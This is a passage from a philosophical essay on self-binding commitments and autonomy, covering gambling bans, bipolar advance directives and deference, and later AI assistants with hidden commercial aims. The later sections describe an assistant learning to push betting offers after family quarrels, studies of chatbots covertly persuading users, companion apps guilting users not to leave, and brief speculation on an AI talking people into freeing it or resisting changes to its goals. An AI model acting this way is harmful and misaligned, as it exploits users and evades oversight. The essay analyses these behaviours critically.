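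Even pigeons can bind themselves to an earlier choice. In experiments by the psychologist Howard Rachlin, which Hall and colleagues describe, pigeons preferred two morsels of food after 14 seconds to one after 10. But if they could reconsider at the ten-second mark, they took the single morsel. When the experimenters added a button that removed the chance to reconsider, the pigeons consistently pecked it. A common model of such reversals, associated with the psychiatrist George Ainslie, divides the size of a reward by one plus the delay, here in seconds. At the start, the single morsel is worth about 0.09 and the pair about 0.13. Ten seconds later, the single morsel is worth 1 and the pair only 0.4.

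Presumably none of the pigeons had thought about what it wanted to be like. Binding oneself can therefore secure a larger reward without being an act of self-government. The gambler's ban is an exercise of her autonomy because she has reasons for it, which she can examine and revise.

### Machines that hold people to their plans

Most of the ways people bind themselves are too weak. Hall and colleagues tell the story of a young African American man who promised to pay the Ku Klux Klan $20 for every cigarette he smoked. The penalty is horrible, but nothing makes him pay it once he has smoked. If he could force himself to pay, he could presumably force himself not to smoke. Resolutions of the form "when this happens, I will do that" help people carry out their plans, but they work less well for impulsive people and still depend on a strong commitment to the goal.

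Hall and colleagues therefore want technology to enforce commitments. For small temptations they propose "micro-precommitment", which is quick to set up, has mild consequences and soon expires. A remote control might switch off the television and keep it off for an hour. Someone on an urgent errand who can't resist shoes might use her phone to tag a shoe shop ahead, so that her credit card would lock if she went in. She could shop there as usual the next day.

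Larger problems need stronger commitments. A smoker might wear a bracelet that detects nicotine and takes money from his bank account in proportion to how much he smokes. Other sensors could detect when he was about to lapse and call fellow members of his programme for support. Hall and colleagues think that such strong commitments should be slow to enter, so that they reflect what the person really wants. A casino, for example, should discuss a ban with the gambler before agreeing to it. Someone who stakes her savings in a fit of remorse could lose far more than the afternoon she would lose by tagging the wrong shop.

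If entry is slow, the gambler may lose her wages while she waits. She could avoid this by accepting a one-week ban at once and using the week to decide on a longer one. Quick entry is also less of a concern when the commitment is narrow. GamStop, a British scheme that blocks people from licensed gambling websites, is quick to join, and members can't cancel before the end of the period they choose, which can be up to five years. But someone who joins rashly loses only access to those sites.

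Hall and colleagues see it as an advantage that nobody can sway such systems. But if excuses can't change a machine's decision, good reasons may not change it either. If the smoker switched to nicotine patches, a bracelet that measured only nicotine would fine him for trying to quit. He would need to be able to appeal to someone who is harder to fool than he is.

### When neither preference is clearly the true one

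Slow entry helps only if the gambler has a true preference that waiting can reveal. Rachlin doubted that people with addictions have clear moments at which one strong preference gives way to its opposite. In his view, they experience "a continuous opposition of forces" and seem to alternate at random between making resolutions and breaking them. If the gambler wants to stop on Mondays and bet on Tuesdays, a ban she signs on Monday may enforce Monday's preference only because she acted on it first.

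The ban can't be justified by the fact that she asked for it before she wanted to bet. Suppose that on Tuesday, when she wants to bet, she signs an agreement that no casino may accept a ban from her for a year. Hardly anyone would think the casinos should hold her to it the following Monday. So if we respect Monday's ban but not Tuesday's agreement, our reason must be something other than which wish came first.

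Monday's wish may fit her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts of autonomy on which a motive has a person's support only if it is compatible with her plans, because plans connect her earlier and later selves. If she has arranged her rent, her job and her promises to her sister around not betting, Monday's wish has this support. But if she has dropped the plan every Tuesday for a year, it is hardly settled.

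Another possibility is that the two wishes differ in how many options they leave her. If she is banned for a month, she misses some evenings at the tables but can go back later if she still wants to, whereas she might lose her home if she spends the month betting. This is a good reason to enforce a short ban, though not a lifelong one, even if neither preference is truer than the other.

People who are divided about a habit also resist the restraints they choose for themselves. Some alcoholics who take Antabuse, a drug that makes drinking alcohol extremely unpleasant, sip slowly enough to avoid its effects. Others drink regardless, and many refuse to take it. Hall and colleagues regard this as a warning rather than a reason to give up on such restraints, since people put a great deal of money and effort into changing their habits. This shows that people want help, but it doesn't show that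 the wish for help is more truly their own than the wish to drink.

### Directives for a future crisis

The self that makes the plan may be easier to distinguish from the self that resists it in bipolar disorder than in addiction, because severe episodes usually come and go. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a patient consents in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team sign the document, and that the patient can't revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers.

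*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for someone to state that she wanted her advance care plan respected even if she disagreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77 percent were in favour, 13 percent undecided and 10 percent against. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 of them, many of whom gave more than one. In this smaller group 82 percent were in favour, but 77 percent is the better guide to opinion because undecided people were much less likely to explain their answers.

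| Reason mentioned | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking can still be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as earlier treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Benefits to autonomy, empowerment or rights | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Difficulties in writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
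| Practical harms, such as unsuitable treatment | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Harms to autonomy, self-respect or rights | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters mostly thought that their decisions while ill were not really theirs, or at least not good ones. One supporter, who had given staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Opponents often worried that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the directive. One opponent enjoyed being manic and got a lot done in that state, but was far more destructive when depressed. This person expected psychiatrists to push for a directive that covered both states, and might have accepted one limited to depression.

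The charity emailed the survey to 20,134 people, and fewer than 6 percent completed it or the version for carers. Most of those who gave reasons were well-educated white British women, and people already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to respond. The question didn't mention force, so some people may have supported advance care plans without supporting compulsory treatment. Still, about 36 percent of those in favour had themselves been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 percent of those against, though the second group was small. In the wider survey, reported in *Why have I not been told about this?*, interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services.

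People who answer such a survey while well are also judging for themselves when ill, when they might answer differently. But they remember both states, and many described a marked change in their ability to decide, not just in what they wanted. This is a good reason for doctors to follow the wish a person expressed earlier, while well.

The hardest case is a patient who can still make her own decisions when the doctors arrive. Gergel and colleagues mention a proposal to enforce directives even then, but most of their respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once illness had impaired their judgement. A casino may turn the gambler away without testing her judgement, because it only refuses to do business with her. A hospital that detains and medicates a patient does far more, so it needs stronger grounds for ignoring what she says now.

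Laws differ on how much a patient's present wishes count. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* reports that Swiss doctors must follow an advance directive except in certain cases, such as when they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. If refusing treatment during a crisis counts as a current wish, this exception would defeat a self-binding directive exactly when the patient wanted it to apply.

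The Netherlands has had specific legislation on self-binding directives since 2008. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy for patients. One patient had used her directive to rule out a hospital where she knew too many people, so it limited the staff as well as empowering them. Another said that without a directive nobody could admit her in time, because she never became dangerous enough to meet the usual legal standard. Some patients accepted treatment voluntarily after their directive reminded them of what they had wanted.

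These reports are encouraging, but the researchers found the patients through professionals who worked with directives, so they may have missed people with worse experiences. Few Dutch patients have a directive, and the legal procedure for using one is slow and complicated, which is a serious fault in a tool meant for early treatment.

### Living under someone else's orders

A directive covers a crisis that the patient can describe in advance, but a monk who vows obedience to his abbot, or a soldier who enlists, accepts orders that nobody has yet thought of. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a "Deferential Wife", who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he likes, and moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is proud to serve him. To isolate the problem, philosophers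 usually assume that nobody forces her and that she has reasonable alternatives, though this is true of few real women in her position.

Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-written lives*, distinguishes this kind of deference from trust in an expert. The wife treats the fact that her husband wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A patient who trusts her doctor relies instead on the doctor's judgement. If she learned that her doctor had a grudge against her and had recommended one medicine to harm her while privately judging another to be best, she would take the second, provided she still trusted the doctor's expertise. Deference also differs from love, since a loving wife might refuse to buy her husband the cigarettes he wants.

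Gerald Dworkin held that choosing to live under restrictions, even those of a monastery or an army, doesn't in itself make a person less autonomous. He allowed that someone could coherently say, "My autonomy consists in being a slave." Such a person can still identify with what motivates her, as his account requires. This view avoids the conclusion that a thoughtful monk doesn't run his own life merely because he has chosen an unusual one. But it doesn't protect the monk if he stops identifying with the life he chose and can't leave.

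Marina Oshana disagrees with Dworkin. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), she argues that autonomy depends on a person's relations with other people as well as on her psychology. Garnett describes two examples from Oshana's later work. The "Taliban Woman" has little control over her life and approves of this, while the "Would-be Surrendered Woman" has control and wishes she didn't. Oshana judges only the second to be autonomous, because on her view autonomy depends on the control a person actually has.

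Oshana's view explains what is wrong with the position of a contented slave, whose master has unchecked power over him. It is less plausible if it implies that choosing to give up control makes no difference to whether someone is autonomous. Two men in a monastery may keep the same hours and obey the same orders, one because he took vows and the other because kidnappers left him there. Neither has much control over his day, but only the first chose this life.

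Garnett accommodates both views by separating two levels of autonomy. He imagines a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army, enlists in wartime, and then can't leave because the army shoots deserters. She lacks first-order autonomy, since others direct what she does, but has second-order autonomy, since she chose to live that way. Garnett calls such a person "autonomously nonautonomous". He thinks that being the full author of one's life requires both levels. A man who dreams of being an architect but takes over the family farm because his father wants him to is like a novelist who chooses to write up somebody else's plot, and whose story is therefore less his own than it might have been.

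This describes the soldier better than either Dworkin's or Oshana's view does by itself. But she can lose control at Garnett's second level. If she comes to hate the war and the army keeps her there by threatening to shoot her, her earlier choice explains how she got there but no longer gives her control at either level.

### Answering for one's deference

Andrea Westlund takes a position between Dworkin and Oshana. She allows that a deferential person can be autonomous, provided she holds herself answerable for her deference. Westlund (2011) explains in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that this means feeling that one owes others a response to legitimate questions about one's commitments, at least under certain conditions.

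Suppose a friend asks the Deferential Wife why her husband should decide where they live. If her deference is "deep" in Westlund's sense, she treats the question as one for her husband and refers it to him. If she is answerable, she takes it as hers to answer, and might say that her religion requires obedience, then listen when the friend objects. She must be open to the possibility that she can't defend her way of life, though she needn't win the argument.

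John Christman suggests that Westlund is really describing an ability to sort through one's reasons, which some people could have without depending on social relationships. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person lacks any sense that she ought to answer for herself, even though she may be quite able to construct arguments. This seems right, because a barrister can argue well for a client without privately taking the client's side.

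It can be hard to tell whether someone is answerable. The choice-blindness experiments showed how readily people justify choices they never made, and Garnett notes that a deferential person may always find independent reasons for doing what the other person wants. Seeing how she responds when the other person's wishes change would be more revealing. If a wife praises the countryside when her husband wants to live there, and the city as soon as he prefers that, she is probably not acting on the reasons she gives. But a woman who chose a conservative husband because she already wanted a conservative life might refuse to follow him to a beach hut in Bermuda, which would show that she had only appeared to defer to him.

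Westlund's condition concerns the wife's state of mind, however, and largely leaves out her husband's power. She might remain answerable for ten years, explaining her obedience thoughtfully, then change her mind after talking with a friend and find that she can't leave because he controls all the money. Being ready to reconsider protects a person's autonomy only if she can act on what she concludes.

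### Scope, duration, exit and oversight

John Stuart Mill discussed the extreme case, selling oneself into slavery, in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought the law should refuse to enforce such a contract. We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that he be free not to be free.

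This argument seems to prove too much, since a volunteer on a fatal expedition also ends all his future choices. But the slave, unlike the volunteer, goes on living and wanting things, while his master uses the old contract to overrule him. Even if the contract isn't enforced, he can serve the master for as long as he wants to. Dworkin could therefore accept that a willing slave is autonomous and still agree with Mill that the contract shouldn't be enforced.

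Submitting to slavery means giving up all control permanently, but other arrangements require giving up less. Broad authority is more dangerous partly because it can take away a person's means of questioning it. If the gambler's sister keeps the gambler's bank card, the gambler can still decide where to work, whom to see and whether the arrangement is a good one. If her sister also chose her friends and read her letters, the gambler would have fewer people to consult and fewer chances to find out what she wanted by making her own decisions.

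Mill also discussed Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal relations or services should be legally binding only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by saying so. Mill thought this was too simple, because others may have built their lives around the promise, and a marriage may have produced children. But a spouse who leaves can still owe support to those she leaves behind, so other people's claims don't usually require her to remain under anyone's orders.

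How long a commitment lasts matters less when people can leave early. A monk who vows obedience for life but can walk out tomorrow may have more control over his future than a soldier who has signed up for four years. But people have to be able to leave in practice, and a monk of sixty with no savings or friends outside the monastery may find it hard to leave even if nobody stops him.

Ulysses and the gambler can both predict when they will want to escape for bad reasons, so Ulysses needed to have no way out for a while, and the gambler needs a slow one. A monk has no similar way to tell which of his doubts are bad reasons to leave. His abbot might tell him that his doubts are the temptation his vow was meant to resist, just as the casino dismisses the gambler's pleas. If the abbot can treat every doubt as temptation, the monk can never count as having changed his mind.

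Somebody other than the person in charge therefore needs to judge whether a later wish is a lapse or a change of mind. Van Melle and colleagues mention an informal survey in which psychiatric patients, relatives and professionals suggested, among other things, involving a third party when the patient writes a directive and holding a hearing before staff enforce it. Such checks take time, as the Dutch procedures show, so they suit a compulsory stay in hospital better than a locked credit card. The gambler's sister can refuse to hand over the card on the 20th without asking anyone. But if the gambler wants to end the whole arrangement, and her sister has come to enjoy running her finances, they should ask someone else to decide.

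## When a machine serves someone else's aims

A sister who looks after the gambler's money may come to enjoy the power it gives her. An AI assistant doing the same job presumably wouldn't enjoy that power, but a company could profit from its advice. Suppose the gambler has an assistant on her phone that can read her messages, calendar and bank account, and she has asked it to help her stop betting. She doesn't know that a betting firm pays the assistant's developer whenever a user deposits money with the firm. On Friday she asks what to do that evening, and the assistant recommends a quiz night at a bar full of betting machines.

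If a friend had taken money to recommend the bar, most people would say he had manipulated her. It is less clear who has manipulated her here, or whether the assistant could be the second agent.

### Can a machine manipulate?

Many philosophers, including Marcia Baron, think that manipulators must be able to form intentions. Jongepier and Klenk take from Baron the example that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying you hadn't realised you were doing it. If machines can't form intentions, they are at most instruments of the people who do. On this view, the assistant makes the betting firm more powerful, but only the firm and the developer manipulate the gambler.

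This works well if the firm told the developer to send gamblers to the bar. The assistant then carries out their intention by proxy, like the surgeon's implanted device in Buckareff's example. But suppose nobody chose the method, and the developer only programmed the assistant to try different approaches and repeat whichever produced the most deposits. It sends an offer to 1,000 users at random times, and 20 bet. It sends the same offer to another 1,000 just after a relative has messaged them about money, and 60 bet. From then on it waits for such messages before sending the offer, though nobody at either company has noticed that users are more likely to bet after receiving them.

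We could still blame the developer for not caring how the assistant got its results. On Klenk's theory, this negligence might even make him a manipulator. But the offers arrive after quarrels because that is when they work, not because he was negligent.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson apply this kind of explanation to manipulation by machines. Their chapter, "Manipulative machines", appears in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They start from definitions based on the effect on the victim, such as Anne Barnhill's. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant ideals, typically against their interests.

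This definition covers too much. In one of their examples, Jane has a superstition about stepping on cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that what a person or machine does can be manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to influence people in that way, whether or not anyone intends it. The mud would have been there whatever its effect on Jane, whereas the assistant's offers arrive after quarrels because people tend to bet then.

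The condition rules out accidents, but many harmless things also satisfy it. A developer may keep a medicine reminder because tests show that it gets people to take their pills. So we also need to know why people respond. If the assistant had found that users bet more when it displayed the odds clearly, it would have learned to inform them, but if its offers work by exploiting their anger, it has learned to manipulate them.

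Pepp and colleagues ask which concept of manipulation would be most useful, and don't insist that the word already means this. We may be speaking loosely when we call a machine manipulative, as when we say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary. They think a concept that doesn't require intentions would help regulators, who could then examine a program's effects without guessing what anyone was thinking. This is a good argument about regulation, but a court deciding whether to punish the developer would still want to know what he intended.

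Dennett's definition requires a controller to want something, so a system with goals of its own would be a controller in the full sense. Some researchers worry about "Oracle AI", an imagined superintelligence that can only answer questions but might talk people into setting it free. Nobody would have asked it to do that, so no human would be the manipulator. Dennett also held that a thing has desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. A system that kept finding new ways to reach the same goal might pass that test. John Searle and others deny that running a program could ever be enough for real desires.

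These views differ on what would stop the manipulation. If the firm and the developer are the only manipulators, they could stop it by ending their agreement. If the assistant has learned to seek deposits, someone also has to change what it optimises. A system that wanted the gambler to bet might resist that change or find a way around it.

The gambler's autonomy depends less on which view is right than on how the system responds to her. When she installs the blocker, offers for betting sites no longer lead to deposits, so the assistant starts recommending bars. The assistant undoes her precautions as the secret controller did, whether or not it wants anything. A program that finished learning before she bought it and couldn't adapt to her would be more like the illness that weakened her resolve.

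### Who holds the authority

The gambler asked for the assistant's help, the developer runs it, and the firm pays for some of its results. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) classes an AI agent as delegated only while somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that sets out what it may do on their behalf and that they can revoke. Under this definition, an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, even if its goals originally came from outside.

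A mandate is different from ownership. The owner keeps the system running and can shut it down, while the principal, who holds the mandate, decides what the system may do on her behalf. The two can be different parties, as when a company operates an agent for a customer. If the customer withdraws her mandate, the agent loses its authority to act for her but may keep running. The owner is then responsible for it.

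Dias Ferreira, who works for Wyrde AI, offers this as a theory and reports no experiments. The theory fits the idea that delegation means keeping the authority to set a task's purpose and to take the task back. It also explains why the gambler's assistant shouldn't keep reading her messages after she cancels it, even though the developer still owns the program.

But an agent can hold a mandate without carrying it out. The gambler can revoke her permission at any time, so the assistant counts as her delegate, yet it is sending her to a bar with betting machines. She has no reason to dismiss the assistant because she doesn't know about the payments. Under the definition, the betting firm could also have given the assistant a mandate, since a principal can be an organisation. The assistant would then have two principals who wanted opposite things, and only the firm would know about the other.

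Longer chains of delegation make this problem worse. Suppose the assistant is honest but passes the gambler's question about Friday to a ticket seller's agent, which earns commission from the bar and chooses the quiz night. She could dismiss the assistant, but she has never heard of the agent. The authority she retains helps her only if it extends to everyone who acts on her request and she can find out when to use it.

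### The four conditions applied to the assistant

When funded by the firm, the assistant meets all four conditions that might explain a loss of autonomy. Changing one condition at a time shows what each contributes.

Suppose first that nobody is paying, and the assistant recommends the bar because an old map lists it as a café. The gambler might still go there and bet. But when she complains, nothing pushes the assistant towards another bar with betting machines. A second agent who pays for recommendations would create that push, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

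If the firm is involved again but the assistant sees only her question about Friday, it can still recommend the bar. It can't pick out her bad evenings, which the well-informed bookmaker could do. With full access it can, but it still has to influence her through words and timing rather than by altering her brain.

If the commission came from a cinema instead of a betting firm, it would hardly conflict with her plans. She might see a film she liked slightly less than the one she would have picked herself, much as her cautious sister locks away slightly too much money. Taking commission therefore doesn't by itself make an assistant work against its user's plans, but the betting firm's commission does, because the firm pays for deposits, and each deposit means the assistant has failed at the task she set.

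Consent is the least clear of the four. The gambler accepted terms that allowed "personalised offers from partners" when she installed the assistant. She agreed to see advertisements, which is different from agreeing to let the assistant work against her instructions. If the developer had explained the firm's payments and she had kept the assistant because it was free, she would have consented to the arrangement. She could also have treated its suggestions with suspicion, though that would have protected her only if people who know about an assistant's hidden aim can resist its influence.

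### Experiments on hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when users don't know that an AI assistant serves someone else's aims. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had one with the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

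In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim, 59.6 percent when it also had the tactics, and 28.3 percent when it was neutral. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 percent for the hidden aim and 35.8 percent for the neutral assistant.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 percent. Adding the tactics therefore made little difference. A company that wanted to steer its users might only need to give the assistant an aim, without knowing how the assistant would achieve it.

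Most participants didn't seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial decisions, 86.8 percent of those with the simpler manipulative assistant found it helpful. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, but 13.2 percent of this group mentioned signs of them, as did 28.9 percent of those whose assistant had the manipulative tactics. The decisions were imaginary, so people may have followed advice they would have questioned with their own money at stake.

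In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a more realistic choice. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book, which participants expected to receive. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average accuracy of their answers, scoring those who noticed no bias as zero.

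| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

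The instruction to persuade had a large effect, but conversation alone made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did hardly better than the search page. The persuasive chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but users were especially likely to choose one when the chatbot also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Users would find this hard to spot, because they would have to notice the chatbot's lack of enthusiasm for books they didn't choose.

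It is less clear that the chatbots harmed anyone. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to do so than the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people were genuinely convinced. But some people did mind the sponsorship: in the persuasion groups, roughly a third kept their book at first, and that share fell by about 5 percentage points once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The experiment measures how strongly a chatbot can steer people towards someone else's aim when they have very little to lose. The gambler's aim conflicts with the firm's, so she might resist more, and would lose more if she didn't.

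An assistant can also influence people while helping them to express themselves. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had people write about social questions with a program that suggested how to finish their sentences in ways that favoured one side. In two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, people's attitudes moved towards that side, and most were unaware of the bias. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

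This resembles choice blindness, in which people defended answers that an experimenter had substituted for their own. Writers using autocomplete may accept the result as theirs even more readily, because they typed much of it themselves. If the gambler's assistant kept suggesting phrases about trust and freedom while helping her write to her sister about their arrangement, she might finish the letter more convinced that she should have her bank card back.

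### When disclosure helps

The labels in the bookshop experiment reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, too small a difference to rule out chance. The researchers also tested the labelled chatbot a few weeks after the unlabelled one, on different people, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings also failed in the autocomplete study, where telling people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift.

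A more detailed disclosure worked better in an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide that goal. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

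Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by only 6.3 among people who saw the instructions. The AI label probably failed because at least 98 percent of every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Yet Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required this kind of disclosure for chatbots and similar systems since 2 August 2026.

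The instructions may have helped because they revealed an aim and a method, whereas the bookshop's labels mainly showed which products were sponsored. The two experiments also differed in subject, and someone who learns that a chatbot is promoting a novel may reasonably think she would enjoy it anyway. Either way, the gambler would learn more from "this assistant earns money when you bet" than from "this assistant uses AI".

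Even showing people the instructions left half of the effect in place, and doing so may work less well once people are used to such notices. It also works only if there are instructions to show. If the assistant learned through trial and error that offers work best after family quarrels, there may be no written record of that, and the developer would have to find out what the program had learned before he could tell the gambler.

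### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A user who notices manipulation can leave, but some programs make leaving harder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six apps that offer friendship or romance. They used another AI model to play the user in 200 short conversations with each app, each ending with a goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies to the goodbye used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint of something interesting to come. The figure ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used such tactics.

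In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
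| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people writing by making them curious, while the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. They didn't stay for enjoyment. About three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One told the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

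Many users could see that the chatbot was manipulating them but still stayed longer. The delays averaged under two minutes, but participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find it much harder to leave. The manipulative replies can also backfire. In a later experiment, they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, particularly when the replies were needy or coercive.

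The audit shows how often the apps give these responses but not why. If a company kept the pleading replies because they lengthened conversations, the replies would meet Pepp and colleagues' condition. If the model merely imitated clingy characters in fiction, they would be closer to the mud on the pavement, at least until the company noticed that they were profitable and left them in. In either case, the replies get in the way of users leaving, which they must be able to do for delegation to be revocable.

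### Therapy chatbots

A therapy chatbot is harder to classify than a shopping assistant because the user wants it to change her. Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel asked in 2023 whether such a program is a tool or an agent. It does more than a tool such as a diary, because it answers the patient and may influence how she understands herself. But they argue that it can't be an equal partner in conversation the way a human therapist can, and that its role should be limited to specific functions.

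This would suit the gambler if she used a chatbot to record what she was thinking before each bet. It becomes more difficult if the chatbot suggests that her real problem is her marriage. A human therapist can explain such a suggestion and take responsibility for it. The chatbot may explain it equally well, but there may be nobody responsible for it. The gambler may still respond to the chatbot as she would to a therapist.

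Companies sometimes benefit from leaving it unclear whether a chatbot is a therapist. *Waiting for a digital therapist* notes that the website of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, called it an "ally" instead of a therapist, but also advertised that it had no appointments or waiting rooms. That invites people to compare using it with seeing a therapist rather than with reading a self-help book. A company that wants this comparison should accept the duties that come with it.

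Such programs can help people. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, in a 2025 trial of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest waited for access. Among those with depression, symptom scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. Users rated their relationship with it much as patients rate theirs with human therapists, a finding that *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* also mentions.

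Because the control group was on a waiting list, the trial can't show whether Therabot was better than another attentive program or a therapist. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which a company with millions of users might not do. Older chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy have a similar record. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety.

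None of these results measures autonomy. A patient could feel better because the chatbot had helped her keep her own resolutions, or because it had gradually taken over her decisions. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm in such relationships comes from how they develop, so inspecting one reply at a time will miss it. The same sympathetic sentence may comfort one user and draw another into dependence. They recommend that systems look for patterns, such as a user handing over more and more important choices.

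This is a sensible way to find the problem, and they want systems to do it without diagnosing users or permanently labeling them. But the chatbot has to follow a user's conversations closely to notice that she is becoming dependent, and a company could use the same observations to keep her subscribing. Greater access can protect the gambler only if something else controls how the company uses it.

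Professional rules deter human therapists from serving someone else's aims. A therapist who took money from a bookmaker to influence a patient would risk her licence. Several American states now regulate chatbots, in different ways. Since August 2025, Illinois has forbidden companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and professionals may not let AI talk to clients as a therapist would. This keeps someone answerable, but the law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a company may be able to avoid the law by not calling its product therapy.

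Utah allows mental health chatbots, but a law that took effect in May 2025 requires companies to identify any advertisement in the conversation and disclose its sponsor. Companies may not use what a patient types to choose or tailor advertisements, except those for the chatbot itself, and they generally can't sell it to others. If the gambler told such a chatbot that her wages made her want to bet, the company couldn't use that to advertise a casino to her. The law thus limits access and makes some opposed plans visible, but it still lets the company encourage her to keep paying for the chatbot.

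California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The suicide procedure may save lives. The disclosure rule protects people who are confused about whether they are talking to AI, but hardly anyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was confused about this.

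### The European ban and the duty of loyalty

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, forbids an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
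3. As a result, someone makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

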